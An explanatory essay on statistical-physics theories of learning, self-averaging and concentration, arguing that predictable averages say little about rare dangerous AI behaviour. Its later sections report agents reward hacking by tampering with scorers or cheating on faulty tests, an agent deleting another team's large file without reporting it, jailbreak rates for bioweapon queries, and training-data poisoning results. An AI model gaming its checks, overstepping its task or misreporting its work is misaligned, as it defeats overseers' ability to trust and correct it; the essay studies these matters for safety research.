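# Typical-case theories of learning and rare dangerous behaviours in AI systems

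## What do self-averaging and concentration mean in theories of learning?

Statistical physics explains how large collections of simple parts, such as the atoms in a magnet, come to have stable overall properties. Since the 1980s, physicists have applied the same mathematics to machine learning, with the adjustable weights of a neural network in place of the atoms. The resulting theories predict what a large learning system typically does, such as how often it errs after a given amount of training or how much data it needs before its performance suddenly improves. They are called typical-case or average-case theories because their predictions hold for all but a small fraction of instances of a random learning problem.

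AI safety is particularly concerned with exceptions, because a model that behaves well in nearly every conversation can still do serious harm in the rest, and rare cases have many chances to occur in a large deployment. How much a theory of typical behaviour can explain about rare, dangerous behaviour depends on its assumptions, mainly self-averaging and concentration. Both terms mean that summary quantities take nearly the same value in almost every instance of a large random system. Recent proposals for a "learning mechanics" of deep networks also rely on this property.

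### A perceptron and its teacher

The standard worked example is the perceptron, a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each of the $N$ numbers in its input $\xi$ by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum, $\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot\xi)$, as $+1$ or $-1$. The weight vector $w$ defines a flat boundary through the space of inputs, with outputs of $+1$ on one side and $-1$ on the other.

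In the teacher–student setting, a second perceptron with fixed weights $v$ supplies the correct answers. The student receives $P=\alpha N$ random inputs with the teacher's labels, so $\alpha$ is the number of examples per weight. The student's training error is the fraction of these examples it misclassifies, and its generalization error $\epsilon_g$ is the probability that it misclassifies a new input from the same distribution. Since the teacher is also a perceptron, at least one setting of the student's weights reproduces every label. The set of all such settings is called the version space, and many learning rules differ only in which point of it they pick.

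Only the directions of $v$ and $w$ matter, so theorists fix both lengths at $\sqrt{N}$ and define the overlap $R = v\cdot w/N$. It equals 1 when student and teacher point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The two disagree exactly on the inputs that lie between their boundaries, and for large $N$ this gives

$$\epsilon_g=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos R .$$

A student with an overlap of 0 has a generalization error of 50%, the same as random guessing. The error falls to about 14% at an overlap of 0.9 and about 4.5% at 0.99. The student may have a million weights, but its generalization error depends only on the overlap. The overlap is an order parameter, one of a few summary quantities that describe a large system.

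Typical-case results are precise. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) lists the errors of several learning rules when $\alpha$, the number of training examples per weight, is large. A student that picks a random point of the version space has an error of about $0.625/\alpha$. Placing the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples lowers this to about $0.5005/\alpha$, and the Bayesian optimum is about $0.442/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 10$, the errors are roughly 6%, 5% and 4%.

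This precision requires narrower assumptions. As Cui (2024) explains in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, a theory of this kind starts from a specific data distribution, target function, and model with its training procedure. The older worst-case bounds of computer science hold for every data distribution, but they are coarser. They described a smooth improvement with more data where the physicists' calculations found abrupt jumps to perfect generalization. A typical-case theory always averages over an ensemble, which is a set of systems with a probability assigned to each. Here the ensemble contains all possible teachers and training sets.

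### Two definitions of predictability

Two students trained on different random training sets will not have exactly the same generalization error. Let $X$ be any such quantity, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over the ensemble. *On the multifractal statistics of the local order parameter* (2007) measures the variation between samples by the relative variance,

$$\rho_X(N)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]-\mathbb{E}[X]^2}{\mathbb{E}[X]^2}.$$

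The quantity $X$ is self-averaging if $\rho_X(N)\to 0$ as $N\to\infty$. A single large system is then representative of the whole ensemble. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (Aubin, 2020) gives a closely related definition, in which the probability that $X$ differs from its average by more than any fixed margin goes to zero.

Physicists expect self-averaging because a large sample often amounts to many small ones. If a magnet is divided into blocks much wider than the distance over which its atoms influence one another, the blocks are nearly independent. The magnet's free energy, a summary quantity, is then a sum over the blocks plus small corrections at their surfaces. The relative variance of such a sum falls in inverse proportion to the number of blocks. Aubin presents this argument and notes that it does not apply when every part interacts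 with every other. A perceptron is such a system, since each training example ties all $N$ weights together. For these systems, researchers very often assume self-averaging, and mathematicians have proved it in some models.

Self-averaging concerns a limit, and the definition contains no information about how quickly a system approaches it. A concentration inequality does contain that information. A standard one, McDiarmid's inequality, applies to a function $f$ of $n$ independent random variables when a change in any single variable can move $f$ by at most $c/n$. Then

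$$\Pr\big(|f-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\,e^{-2nt^2/c^2}.$$

Suppose a developer measures a model's error rate on 10,000 independent test inputs. One input can change the measured rate by at most 1/10,000, so $c=1$. The chance that the measurement misses the true rate by two percentage points or more is below 0.07%, and the bound for five points is around $10^{-21}$. Averages satisfy the condition on $f$ because no single input has much influence on them, but the worst outcome in a sample does not, because one input can determine it.

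### Why physicists average a logarithm

To calculate typical behaviour, physicists treat the training cost $E(w)$ of a weight vector as an energy. Each weight vector gets a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E(w)}$, where the inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how much of the probability goes to low-cost weights. As $\beta$ grows, all of it moves to the minima of the cost, where an ideal training procedure would end. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to one is the partition function,

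$$Z=\int e^{-\beta E(w)}\,p(w)\,dw ,$$

with $p(w)$ for any prior constraint on the weights. Its logarithm, multiplied by $-1/\beta$, is the free energy. Whoever has $\log Z$ has most of the macroscopic description, since its derivatives yield the average cost and the size of the fluctuations around it, as Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, derives.

The partition function $Z$ depends on the training set, so a typical-case theory has to average over training sets at some point. It is usually better to average $\log Z$, which grows only in proportion to $N$ and tends to self-average. Averaging $Z$ itself is easier but usually wrong, because $Z$ varies exponentially with $N$ and a modest change in the exponent changes $Z$ enormously.

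A toy example shows the difference between averaging $\log Z$ and averaging $Z$. Suppose $Z=e^{N}$ for nearly all training sets and $Z=e^{3N}$ for a fraction $e^{-N}$ of them. At $N=100$ that fraction is about 4 in $10^{44}$, so nobody will ever encounter one of the exceptions, and the average of $\log Z$, divided by $N$, is almost exactly 1. But the exceptions contribute $e^{-N}\cdot e^{3N}=e^{2N}$ to the average of $Z$, far more than the $e^{N}$ from all the other training sets. The logarithm of that average, divided by $N$, is therefore almost exactly 2, which doesn't describe the training sets that occur in practice.

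Physicists call the average of the logarithm the quenched average and the logarithm of the average the annealed average. The terms come from metallurgy. In a quenched alloy, the impurities are fixed while the atomic magnets keep moving. In the annealed case, Aubin explains, impurities and magnets fluctuate on the same time scale. A training set stays fixed while the weights change, so the quenched average is the right one for learning. Because the logarithm is concave, $\mathbb{E}\log Z\le\log\mathbb{E}Z$, so the annealed average is an upper bound on the quenched average. In some models the two are equal.

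### The replica method

The quenched average is rarely tractable directly. The replica method gets around this with the identity

$$\mathbb{E}[\log Z]=\lim_{n\to0}\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z^n]-1}{n}.$$

For a whole number $n$, $Z^n$ is the partition function of $n$ copies of the student, called replicas, which all learn from the same training set. Scardecchia and Cui both explain the calculation. For the perceptron, it goes roughly as follows.

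1. Write $Z^n$ as an integral over $n$ weight vectors and average over the training set. The replicas did not interact before this step. Averaging over the data they share couples them to one another.
2. Observe that the coupled expression depends on the weights only through overlaps: $q_{ab}=w_a\cdot w_b/N$ between pairs of replicas, and $R_a=w_a\cdot v/N$ between each replica and the teacher. Change variables from the weights to these order parameters.
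3. The integrand now has the form $e^{N F(q,R)}$. When $N$ is large, the neighbourhood of one point dominates the integral, so finding the stationary point of $F$ replaces an integral over an enormous space.
4. Guess a pattern for the overlaps. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, makes all pairs of replicas equally similar. Then treat $n$ as a continuous number and let it go to zero.

The last step is a strange one: it extends a formula derived for whole numbers of replicas to a vanishing number of them. The method also exchanges the limits $N\to\infty$ and $n\to0$ without any guarantee that this is legitimate. Practitioners test the outcome by checking that the solution is stable, that it respects physical constraints and that simulations agree with it. When replica symmetry turns out to be unstable they allow several overlap values, or a whole continuum, a situation that often goes with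 rugged cost landscapes and slow algorithms. The method has a good record all the same. Mathematicians have confirmed its predictions for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a magnet in which every atom interacts at random with every other. (Keeping $n$ above zero gives extra weight to training sets with unusually large $Z$, which is how large-deviation calculations use replicas for atypical samples.)

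The calculation gives an average over training sets. Using that average as a prediction for one particular network also requires assuming that the quantity self-averages.

### What remains at finite size

Buhot and colleagues put that premise to a numerical test. They trained perceptrons with a cost function whose minimum gives the Bayesian, best achievable generalization error. The inputs were random strings of $+1$ and $-1$, and a randomly chosen teacher supplied the labels. They used seven values of $\alpha$ between 1 and 14 and at least seven network sizes for each. For every combination they trained on between 500 and 20,000 separate training sets, with the larger numbers at the smaller sizes, and recorded the generalization error each time. To first order in $1/P$, with $P=\alpha N$, the mean and variance followed

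$$\epsilon_g(\alpha,N)=\epsilon_g(\alpha,\infty)-\frac{\phi(\alpha)}{P},\qquad \sigma_g^2(\alpha,N)=\frac{\psi(\alpha)}{P}.$$

For every $\alpha$, the variance extrapolated to zero at infinite size, and the mean to the value from the replica calculation. The self-averaging assumption is right for this quantity in this model.

At finite size, the mean error is lower than the theory's value. Buhot and colleagues explain this by noting that only $2^N$ different inputs exist, so at fixed $\alpha$ a training set covers a larger share of them when $N$ is small. This shift in the mean shrinks as $1/N$, but the spread, the square root of the variance, shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. At large $N$ the spread is therefore larger than the shift, and some individual perceptrons do worse than the theoretical value even though the average perceptron does better. The corrections also shrink more slowly as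 $N$ grows when $\alpha$ is below about 2, which is close to the number of random labels per weight that a perceptron can store.

There is good evidence about the bulk of the distribution but little about its tails. The variance describes ordinary deviations, and a sample of 20,000 training sets has only about a 2% chance of including a bad draw that has a probability of one in a million.

### Concentration as a starting assumption

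Buhot and colleagues checked self-averaging after the fact, but much of the current literature assumes it from the start. Takahashi (2024), in *A replica analysis of under-bagging*, studies classifiers for data in which one class has far more examples than the other. Under-bagging randomly discards examples of the larger class until the classes balance, trains a classifier, repeats this with other random selections and averages the results. Takahashi begins the derivation by explicitly assuming that the macroscopic properties of the trained classifier concentrate. This means that, in the limit of large size, four summary numbers, including the classifier's alignment with the true class centres, do not vary with the training data, and the distribution of predictions on a new input does not either. Takahashi notes that individual weights still fluctuate from one training set to the next.

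The assumption holds up well in simulation. For a single training set with $N=8{,}192$, the histogram of predictions on 100,000 test inputs matches the theoretical curve, and the variation between training sets shrinks as Takahashi raises $N$ from 256 to 2,048. But with very strong regularization (a penalty on large weights), the weight vector can become so short that theory and finite-size experiments disagree badly.

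More complicated networks need more assumptions of this sort. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) study a two-layer network whose width grows with its input dimension. They assume that certain overlaps between neurons concentrate onto a constant, that the limits of the replica method commute, and that the outputs of the replicas follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which they say they cannot prove. In one set of simulations, they also take a single sampled network as representative of all the networks compatible with its training data. The close agreement between the predicted and simulated error curves supports the assumptions together, but it is weaker support for any one of them, or for predictions about quantities they did not compare.

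### Where self-averaging fails

Physicists have known for decades that self-averaging can fail. *Rugged free-energy landscapes in disordered spin systems* (2011) reports that it fails in the ordered, low-temperature phase of spin glasses, which are magnets with randomly signed interactions. Whether it fails depends on the quantity. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the free energy per atom self-averages at every temperature. But in Giorgio Parisi's solution of the model, the probability distribution of the overlap between two configurations of the same magnet changes from sample to sample at low temperature, however large the samples are. Aubin likewise notes that correlation functions can vary a great deal between samples while the free energy does not.

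Critical points, where a system passes continuously from one phase to another, are the other well-studied case. *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems* reports simulations of two-dimensional magnets with random bond strengths. Away from the critical point, the variance of every quantity examined (energy, magnetization, specific heat and susceptibility) fell in inverse proportion to the area of the sample. At the critical point, the magnetization and susceptibility did not self-average. The energy self-averaged only weakly, as its variance fell more slowly than the inverse of the area.

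The block argument explains why. It needs blocks wider than the correlation length, the distance over which parts of the system influence each other. At a critical point this length becomes infinite, so the system cannot be divided into independent blocks. *Self-Averaging, Distribution of Pseudo-Critical Temperatures and Finite Size Scaling* concludes that when the randomness itself governs the critical point, the relative variance depends only on the ratio of sample size to correlation length. At the critical point this variance stays constant as the sample grows, so a bigger sample is no more representative than a small one. If the randomness is too mild to alter the transition, weak self-averaging still holds.

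Learning also has phase transitions, including the jumps to perfect generalization that Cui describes and a discontinuous transition in the two-layer network of Barbier and colleagues. These transitions need not behave like magnets at a critical point. But a successful check of self-averaging applies only to the quantity and regime tested. Other quantities, and networks close to a transition, need separate checks.

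### Three kinds of randomness

The replica calculations above average over training sets. A deployed AI system involves other sources of chance, so a claim that something "concentrates" is incomplete unless it specifies which source of chance is meant.

Randomness over inputs comes from drawing the questions given to one trained model from some distribution. The generalization error is an average over this randomness. Randomness over sampled outputs means that the same model can give different answers to the same question, because a language model usually picks each successive piece of text at random from probabilities it computes. The perceptron has no such randomness, since its input determines its output. Randomness over training runs covers everything that would make a second model differ from the first: the draw of the data, the initial weights and the order of the examples.

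Takahashi's theory shows how separate such sources can be. It writes the classifier's raw score for an input from one of the two classes as

$$s = B \pm m + \sqrt{q}\,\xi_u + \sqrt{v}\,\eta_u ,$$

where $B$ is a constant offset, $m$ the alignment with the class centres, $\xi_u$ the noise in the input and $\eta_u$ the randomness from selecting training examples. Averaging $K$ classifiers replaces $v$ by $v/K$ and leaves $q$ alone. With enough classifiers the randomness of selection vanishes, and the variation from one input to the next is as large as before. The theory also assumes that every large training set produces the same distribution of scores. Each of the resulting classifiers still makes errors, at a rate that is predictable across training sets and need not be small.

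The distinction matters in practice for rare behaviour. If a developer pools results over many training runs, prompts and sampled answers and finds one harmful answer in 10,000, that rate could have different causes. Every model might give a harmful answer to any prompt with probability 1/10,000. One prompt in 10,000 might draw a harmful answer every time from every model, so a user who finds it can produce the harm at will. Or one training run in 10,000 might yield a model that always answers harmfully. Comparing the harmful-answer rates of different models would reveal the bad training run, because the relative variance across runs would be about 10,000 instead of zero. It would not reveal the bad prompt, which the developer can find only by giving the same model the same prompts repeatedly.

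## Why does a predictable average not limit rare events?

McDiarmid's inequality gives tight control over a test score because no single input can move the score by more than a tiny amount. Whether a catastrophe occurs is a different kind of quantity. It is a yes-or-no function, and one input can switch it from no to yes. Let $f$ equal 1 if at least one of $n$ queries causes a catastrophe, and 0 otherwise. A single query can now change $f$ by 1, so $c=n$ and the inequality becomes

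$$\Pr\big(|f-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\,e^{-2t^2/n}.$$

Since $f$ is 0 or 1, only values of $t$ up to 1 matter. For these values, the right-hand side exceeds 1 once $n$ reaches 3, so it places no limit on the probability.

### The arithmetic of a large deployment

Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one query in ten million, and developers score each response with a loss between 0 and 1. The catastrophic behaviour can raise the average loss by at most $10^{-7}$, but at a billion queries a day it would occur about 100 times daily.

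Nobody would notice the change in the average loss. When the average is measured on 10,000 test inputs, its random error can be as large as 0.005, which is 50,000 times the change. At that noise level, developers would need about 25 trillion inputs to reduce the random error to $10^{-7}$, the size of the change, but they would observe a first case of the behaviour itself after about ten million.

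Giving the catastrophe a much larger loss doesn't help. If it occurs on one in ten million inputs and counts as ten million units, the true average rises by a full unit, but 99.9% of tests with 10,000 inputs contain no case and miss the rise. The larger loss makes the true average reflect the catastrophe, but test averages no longer concentrate near that true average.

If the queries are independent, the daily number of catastrophes stays between roughly 70 and 130 on nearly every day. But it concentrates around the number of queries times the probability of a catastrophe per query, and that probability is unknown.

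A typical-case theory can predict the probability of an event if it directly averages how often that event occurs, as the perceptron theory does for misclassification. The theory's own errors must then be small compared with that probability. An approximation that is off by 0.0001 is very accurate for an error rate of 5% but useless for one of $10^{-7}$. Finite-size corrections like those Buhot and colleagues measured are one source of such errors.

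### What a clean test record rules out

The obvious alternative is to test for the event itself. If a behaviour has probability $p$ per query, then $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to $3/n$. A model with no failures in 10,000 tests could therefore still fail 3 times in 10,000. At a billion queries a day, that leaves room for 300,000 failures a day. To push the bound down to $10^{-7}$, developers would need 30 million clean tests, with queries from the same distribution as those of real users. (The rates that testers have actually measured are the subject of the next section.)

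A model can make no errors on millions of random test inputs and still have errors that are easy to find. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at about 1.5 in ten million. They then searched for errors by starting from an ordinary point on the inner sphere and moving step by step in the direction that most increased the loss. They stayed on the sphere throughout, so every point was a valid input with the same correct label. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

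A simpler network in the same study computes a weighted sum of squared coordinates, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$, and places a point on the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It classifies every point correctly exactly when all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, more than half of the coefficients were outside that range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points. The test found no errors because of self-averaging: a typical input spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the effects of the wrong coefficients average out. The network misclassifies an input that points mostly along a few of the coordinates with the worst coefficients.

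Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and trained it further. The average loss on test data kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose steeply, and after 1,000 steps the search could again find errors, which the further training had created.

### How concentration brings errors close to ordinary inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. On a high-dimensional sphere, concentration itself guarantees that such examples exist for any model with even a small rate of ordinary errors.

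A small step on the sphere can lead from a correct point to an error, but it changes the distance to the nearest error by at most the length of the step. On a high-dimensional sphere, a function that changes this gradually has nearly the same value at almost all points, so nearly all points are about equally far from an error. This distance must be small, because the errors themselves are at distance zero, and if the typical distance were large, such points would be too rare to make up the errors' actual share of the sphere.

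The calculation takes four steps, for a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions with distances along its surface.

1. Let $E$ be the set of errors, which covers a fraction $\mu$ of the sphere, and let $D$ be the median distance from a random point to $E$. Let $A$ be the set of all points at distance $D$ or more from $E$. It covers at least half of the sphere.
2. In high dimensions, almost every point is close to a set that large. By an isoperimetric inequality (a result about how little a set can grow when one adds a margin around it), the points at distance $\varepsilon$ or more from $A$ cover at most a fraction $\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$ of the sphere.
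3. Every error is at least $D$ away from every point of $A$. The inequality with $\varepsilon=D$ therefore applies to the errors, and $\mu\le\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)D^2/2}$.
4. Solving for $D$ gives

$$D\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\,\ln\frac{0.63}{\mu}}\,.$$

With 10,000 dimensions and an error set of measure $\mu=10^{-6}$, this comes to about 0.052 radii. Gilmer and colleagues use a slightly sharper estimate, $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, which gives 0.048 radii. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the bell curve. They calculate the estimate for a single round cap of errors at one pole, the arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from everything else. Two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.57 radii apart, some thirty times as far.

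Intuition from three dimensions is misleading here. On an ordinary sphere, a typical point is a quarter of the way around from a cap with a millionth of the area. In high dimensions, making errors much rarer also adds little to their distance from a typical point. If the errors in the 10,000-dimensional example become a million times rarer, with a measure of $10^{-12}$, the typical distance grows only from 0.048 to 0.070.

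Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs. The measured distances were close to the theoretical maximum for each network's error rate. So on this task, the only way to move errors substantially further away is to make them far rarer.

Two other papers from 2018 widened the argument. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the requirement that the data be uniform. They take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, and write $V$ for the highest density of that class relative to a uniform spread. A random member of the class is then either misclassified already or within $\varepsilon$ of a different label, with probability at least

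$$1-V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

A similar theorem holds for images whose pixel values fill a cube. Because these theorems cover any change of label, they apply even to a classifier that makes no ordinary errors.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a version of this result for every input space in which concentration holds, then applied it to training data. A training set of $m$ independent examples is a point in such a space, where the distance between two sets is the number of examples that differ. Suppose a learning algorithm rarely produces a model with some bad property, but does so with probability at least one over a power of $m$. An adversary who can see the whole training set can then make the property almost certain by replacing $\sqrt{m}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, with other correctly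 labelled ones (for a million examples, $\sqrt{m}$ is 1,000). So a rare bad training run can be close to an ordinary one, just as a rare bad input can be.

### Do real data behave like points on a sphere?

The theorems are correct, but images are not uniform on a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues noted that the guarantee disappears if a class is packed so tightly that $V$ grows exponentially with the dimension. They also argued that high dimension alone does not make classifiers easy to fool. Enlarging the handwritten digits of MNIST by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels raises the dimension without changing how robust the best possible classifier is relative to the size of the image. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were far easier to fool than networks trained on enlarged digits of almost the same dimension. Photographs vary in more ways, so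 their classes are more spread out.

For the original digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set containing 1% of the images, at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. A standard network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore permit a much more robust classifier than training produced.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this comparison into a general method. They searched for a set of images, as large as a realistic classifier's set of errors, that small perturbations could reach from as few images as possible. For CIFAR-10, the set they found contained about 14% of images and could be reached from 29%. A network trained for robustness, with a similar ordinary error rate, failed on 53% under perturbations of the same size. By this estimate,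 concentration forces a failure rate of at most 29%, and the rest of the 53% has some other cause. The gap for MNIST was much smaller, with an estimate of 8% and an actual failure rate of 11%. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), a later, more accurate method of estimating concentration strengthened the conclusion that it accounts for only a small part of image classifiers' vulnerability.

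Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts nearly all of its probability on a region whose volume is exponentially small in the dimension of the data. This condition is not sufficient, because all the classes might concentrate in the same small region. If the classes concentrate in small regions that are well separated, a robust classifier exists, but the proof gives no general method for finding it.

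Real images appear to meet the first condition, but networks are still vulnerable. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, which changed the dimension but not the content. As resolution rose, the classes occupied an exponentially shrinking share of the space, contrary to what most of the inevitability theorems assume. Yet adversarial examples became easier to construct, for both standard and robustness-enhanced networks. Forcing the network to give one particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong answer, and the difference narrowed as resolution rose. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

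So the sphere example proves that rare errors can lie next to almost every ordinary input, but it gives a poor estimate of how much of the problem in real networks comes from concentration. All of these measurements concern images or synthetic points, so they don't show how close an ordinary prompt is to one that makes a language model answer dangerously.

### Learning mechanics and its critics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a physics-like theory of neural network training, which it calls learning mechanics, is taking shape. Its evidence includes exactly solvable toy models, the simpler behaviour of networks in the limit of infinite width or depth, and regularities such as scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and its training data. The theory describes coarse aggregate statistics and explicitly puts accurate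 average-case predictions ahead of rigorous worst-case bounds. There is good reason to do so, because real networks learn and generalize far better than the classical guarantees can explain.

Simon and colleagues also want the theory to provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work". They argue that governments will probably have to regulate powerful AI, and that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. A theory that identifies the relevant variables and mechanisms would help with reliability, oversight and control. It could also support mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, by testing assumptions that researchers often leave implicit, such as that a network represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity. They also answer the objection that AI will soon work out such a theory by itself, saying that people will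 still have to oversee AI systems and will need a theory they can understand.

These are reasonable hopes, but none of them involves the probability of a rare failure, and neither does any of the paper's ten open research directions. Simon and colleagues do ask that the theory be "humble", meaning solid in what it describes and explicit about what it cannot describe. They expect the exceptions to be small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. But a large, conventionally trained network may have a loss close to what the theory predicts and still have a rare dangerous behaviour. To be useful for safety, the theory would have to state which quantities it cannot predict, as well as which networks it does not cover.

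In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that supported the work, Kunin compares the goal to civil engineering, which lets engineers understand the conditions under which a bridge might fall. The comparison is apt, but engineers design bridges for extreme loads as well as average ones. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, an online review of the paper, writes that gas-like behaviour is highly generic, whereas fatigue and fracture strength can depend sensitively on the particular sample. Averages over a large network may well be similarly generic, but it is an open question how far dangerous behaviours depend on the particular network, as fracture strength can depend on the sample.

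The reviewer is sceptical for other reasons, and argues that the paper makes a better case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful. So far, researchers have mainly used learning mechanics to explain facts they already knew. The main exception is a set of rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones, which the reviewer thinks experiments or simple toy models could also have produced. On safety, the reviewer sees no hope that learning mechanics will help us understand the algorithms inside any particular network, "let alone serve as a rigorous tool for auditing".

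Simon and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place their own theory furthest from psychology and expect all three levels to be necessary. Under this division, the theory is not meant to serve as an audit for dangerous behaviour, although it might be meant to provide the foundations for one.

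The commenter blames the lack of practical results on a missing theory of data, arguing that if sophisticated theories of learning are so hard to connect to the most advanced models, the important complexity is probably in the data. The reviewer answers that theory was also elaborate and unhelpful in 2016, that generalization depends on the learning procedure as well as the data, and that an adequate explanation may not exist at all. Simon and colleagues say that theories of learning and of data are both necessary. For rare errors, the work on images partly supports the commenter, because the limits on robustness there depend on how the data are distributed. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, takes a different approach and studies the tail probabilities directly.

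### When an average is enough

For many failures, a developer needs only an average-case theory. Suppose a chatbot answers 2% of factual questions wrongly, and each mistake wastes a minute of a user's time. A test on 10,000 questions measures the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. At a billion questions a day, the chatbot makes about 20 million mistakes, and if the mistakes are independent, chance changes that total by less than 0.1% from day to day. A theory that predicts how the rate falls with more training data also predicts how much time users will lose, so the developer can decide whether more training is worth the money.

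The example works because the failures are frequent enough to measure, each adds little to the total harm, and people can correct them afterwards.

A failure that does irreversible damage might have a probability of $10^{-12}$ per query. At a billion queries a day, the expected number of cases would be 0.37 a year, and the chance of at least one within the year would be about 31%. Most years would have no cases, so the developer would learn almost nothing about the risk from them, and the first case would do irreversible damage before the developer could adjust.

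## How often do dangerous behaviours occur, and does the rate vary between training runs?

A failure with a probability of $10^{-12}$ per query would almost certainly never appear in testing. The misbehaviour that testers find in AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) is far more common. The best-measured kind is reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies a task's scoring without doing the job properly.

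### Measured rates

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent tasked with freeing up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

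Cheating rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes similar measurements of unprompted cheating. An automated monitor reads each agent's reasoning and actions, but it can miss cases, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

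Cheating is therefore not rare in these tests. Even the lowest rate is high enough that small errors in a theory would hardly matter, so a typical-case theory could in principle predict these rates just as it predicts a perceptron's error rate.

A theory that predicts how often dangerous behaviours occur would have to describe the tasks as well as the training, because small changes to a task can greatly change the rate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

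An average over scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A model with an average rate of 0.8% might cheat in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

Severe harm from AI agents could be rare even though cheating is common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many agent runs they came from, so they can't be used to calculate a rate per run.

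Dangerous answers are also measurable when someone deliberately tries to get them. On Gray Swan's test of attacks that seek help with biological weapons, a single attempt gets past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. An attacker can try many times. (Rates too low to observe in a feasible number of samples need the special methods of low probability estimation.)

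### Would a second training run give the same rate?

Gray Swan tests the models that developers release. Researchers train many copies of a model with different random seeds to learn whether another training run would have produced the same rate of dangerous behaviour. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. If a rate self-averages, it should be nearly the same in all copies of a large model.

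Ordinary error rates are roughly the same across training runs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 copies of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. Their average accuracy on the test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points between runs. The best and worst copies were 1.4 points apart, which might suggest that some random seeds produce better models.

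Jordan showed that nearly all of this spread comes from the limited size of the test set. He first measured how often each test image was misclassified across the 60,000 runs. From these frequencies he calculated the spread that would result if a network's errors on different images were independent of one another. It came to 0.145 points. Subtracting the variances leaves the spread in the true error rate, the rate on an unlimited supply of similar images:

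$$\sqrt{0.149^2-0.145^2}\approx 0.03\ \text{percentage points}.$$

Jordan's estimate using unrounded figures is 0.033 points. The average error rate is about 5.6%, so the relative variance $\rho_X$ is about $3.5\times10^{-5}$. A seed that did well on one half of the test images did almost no better than average on the other half.

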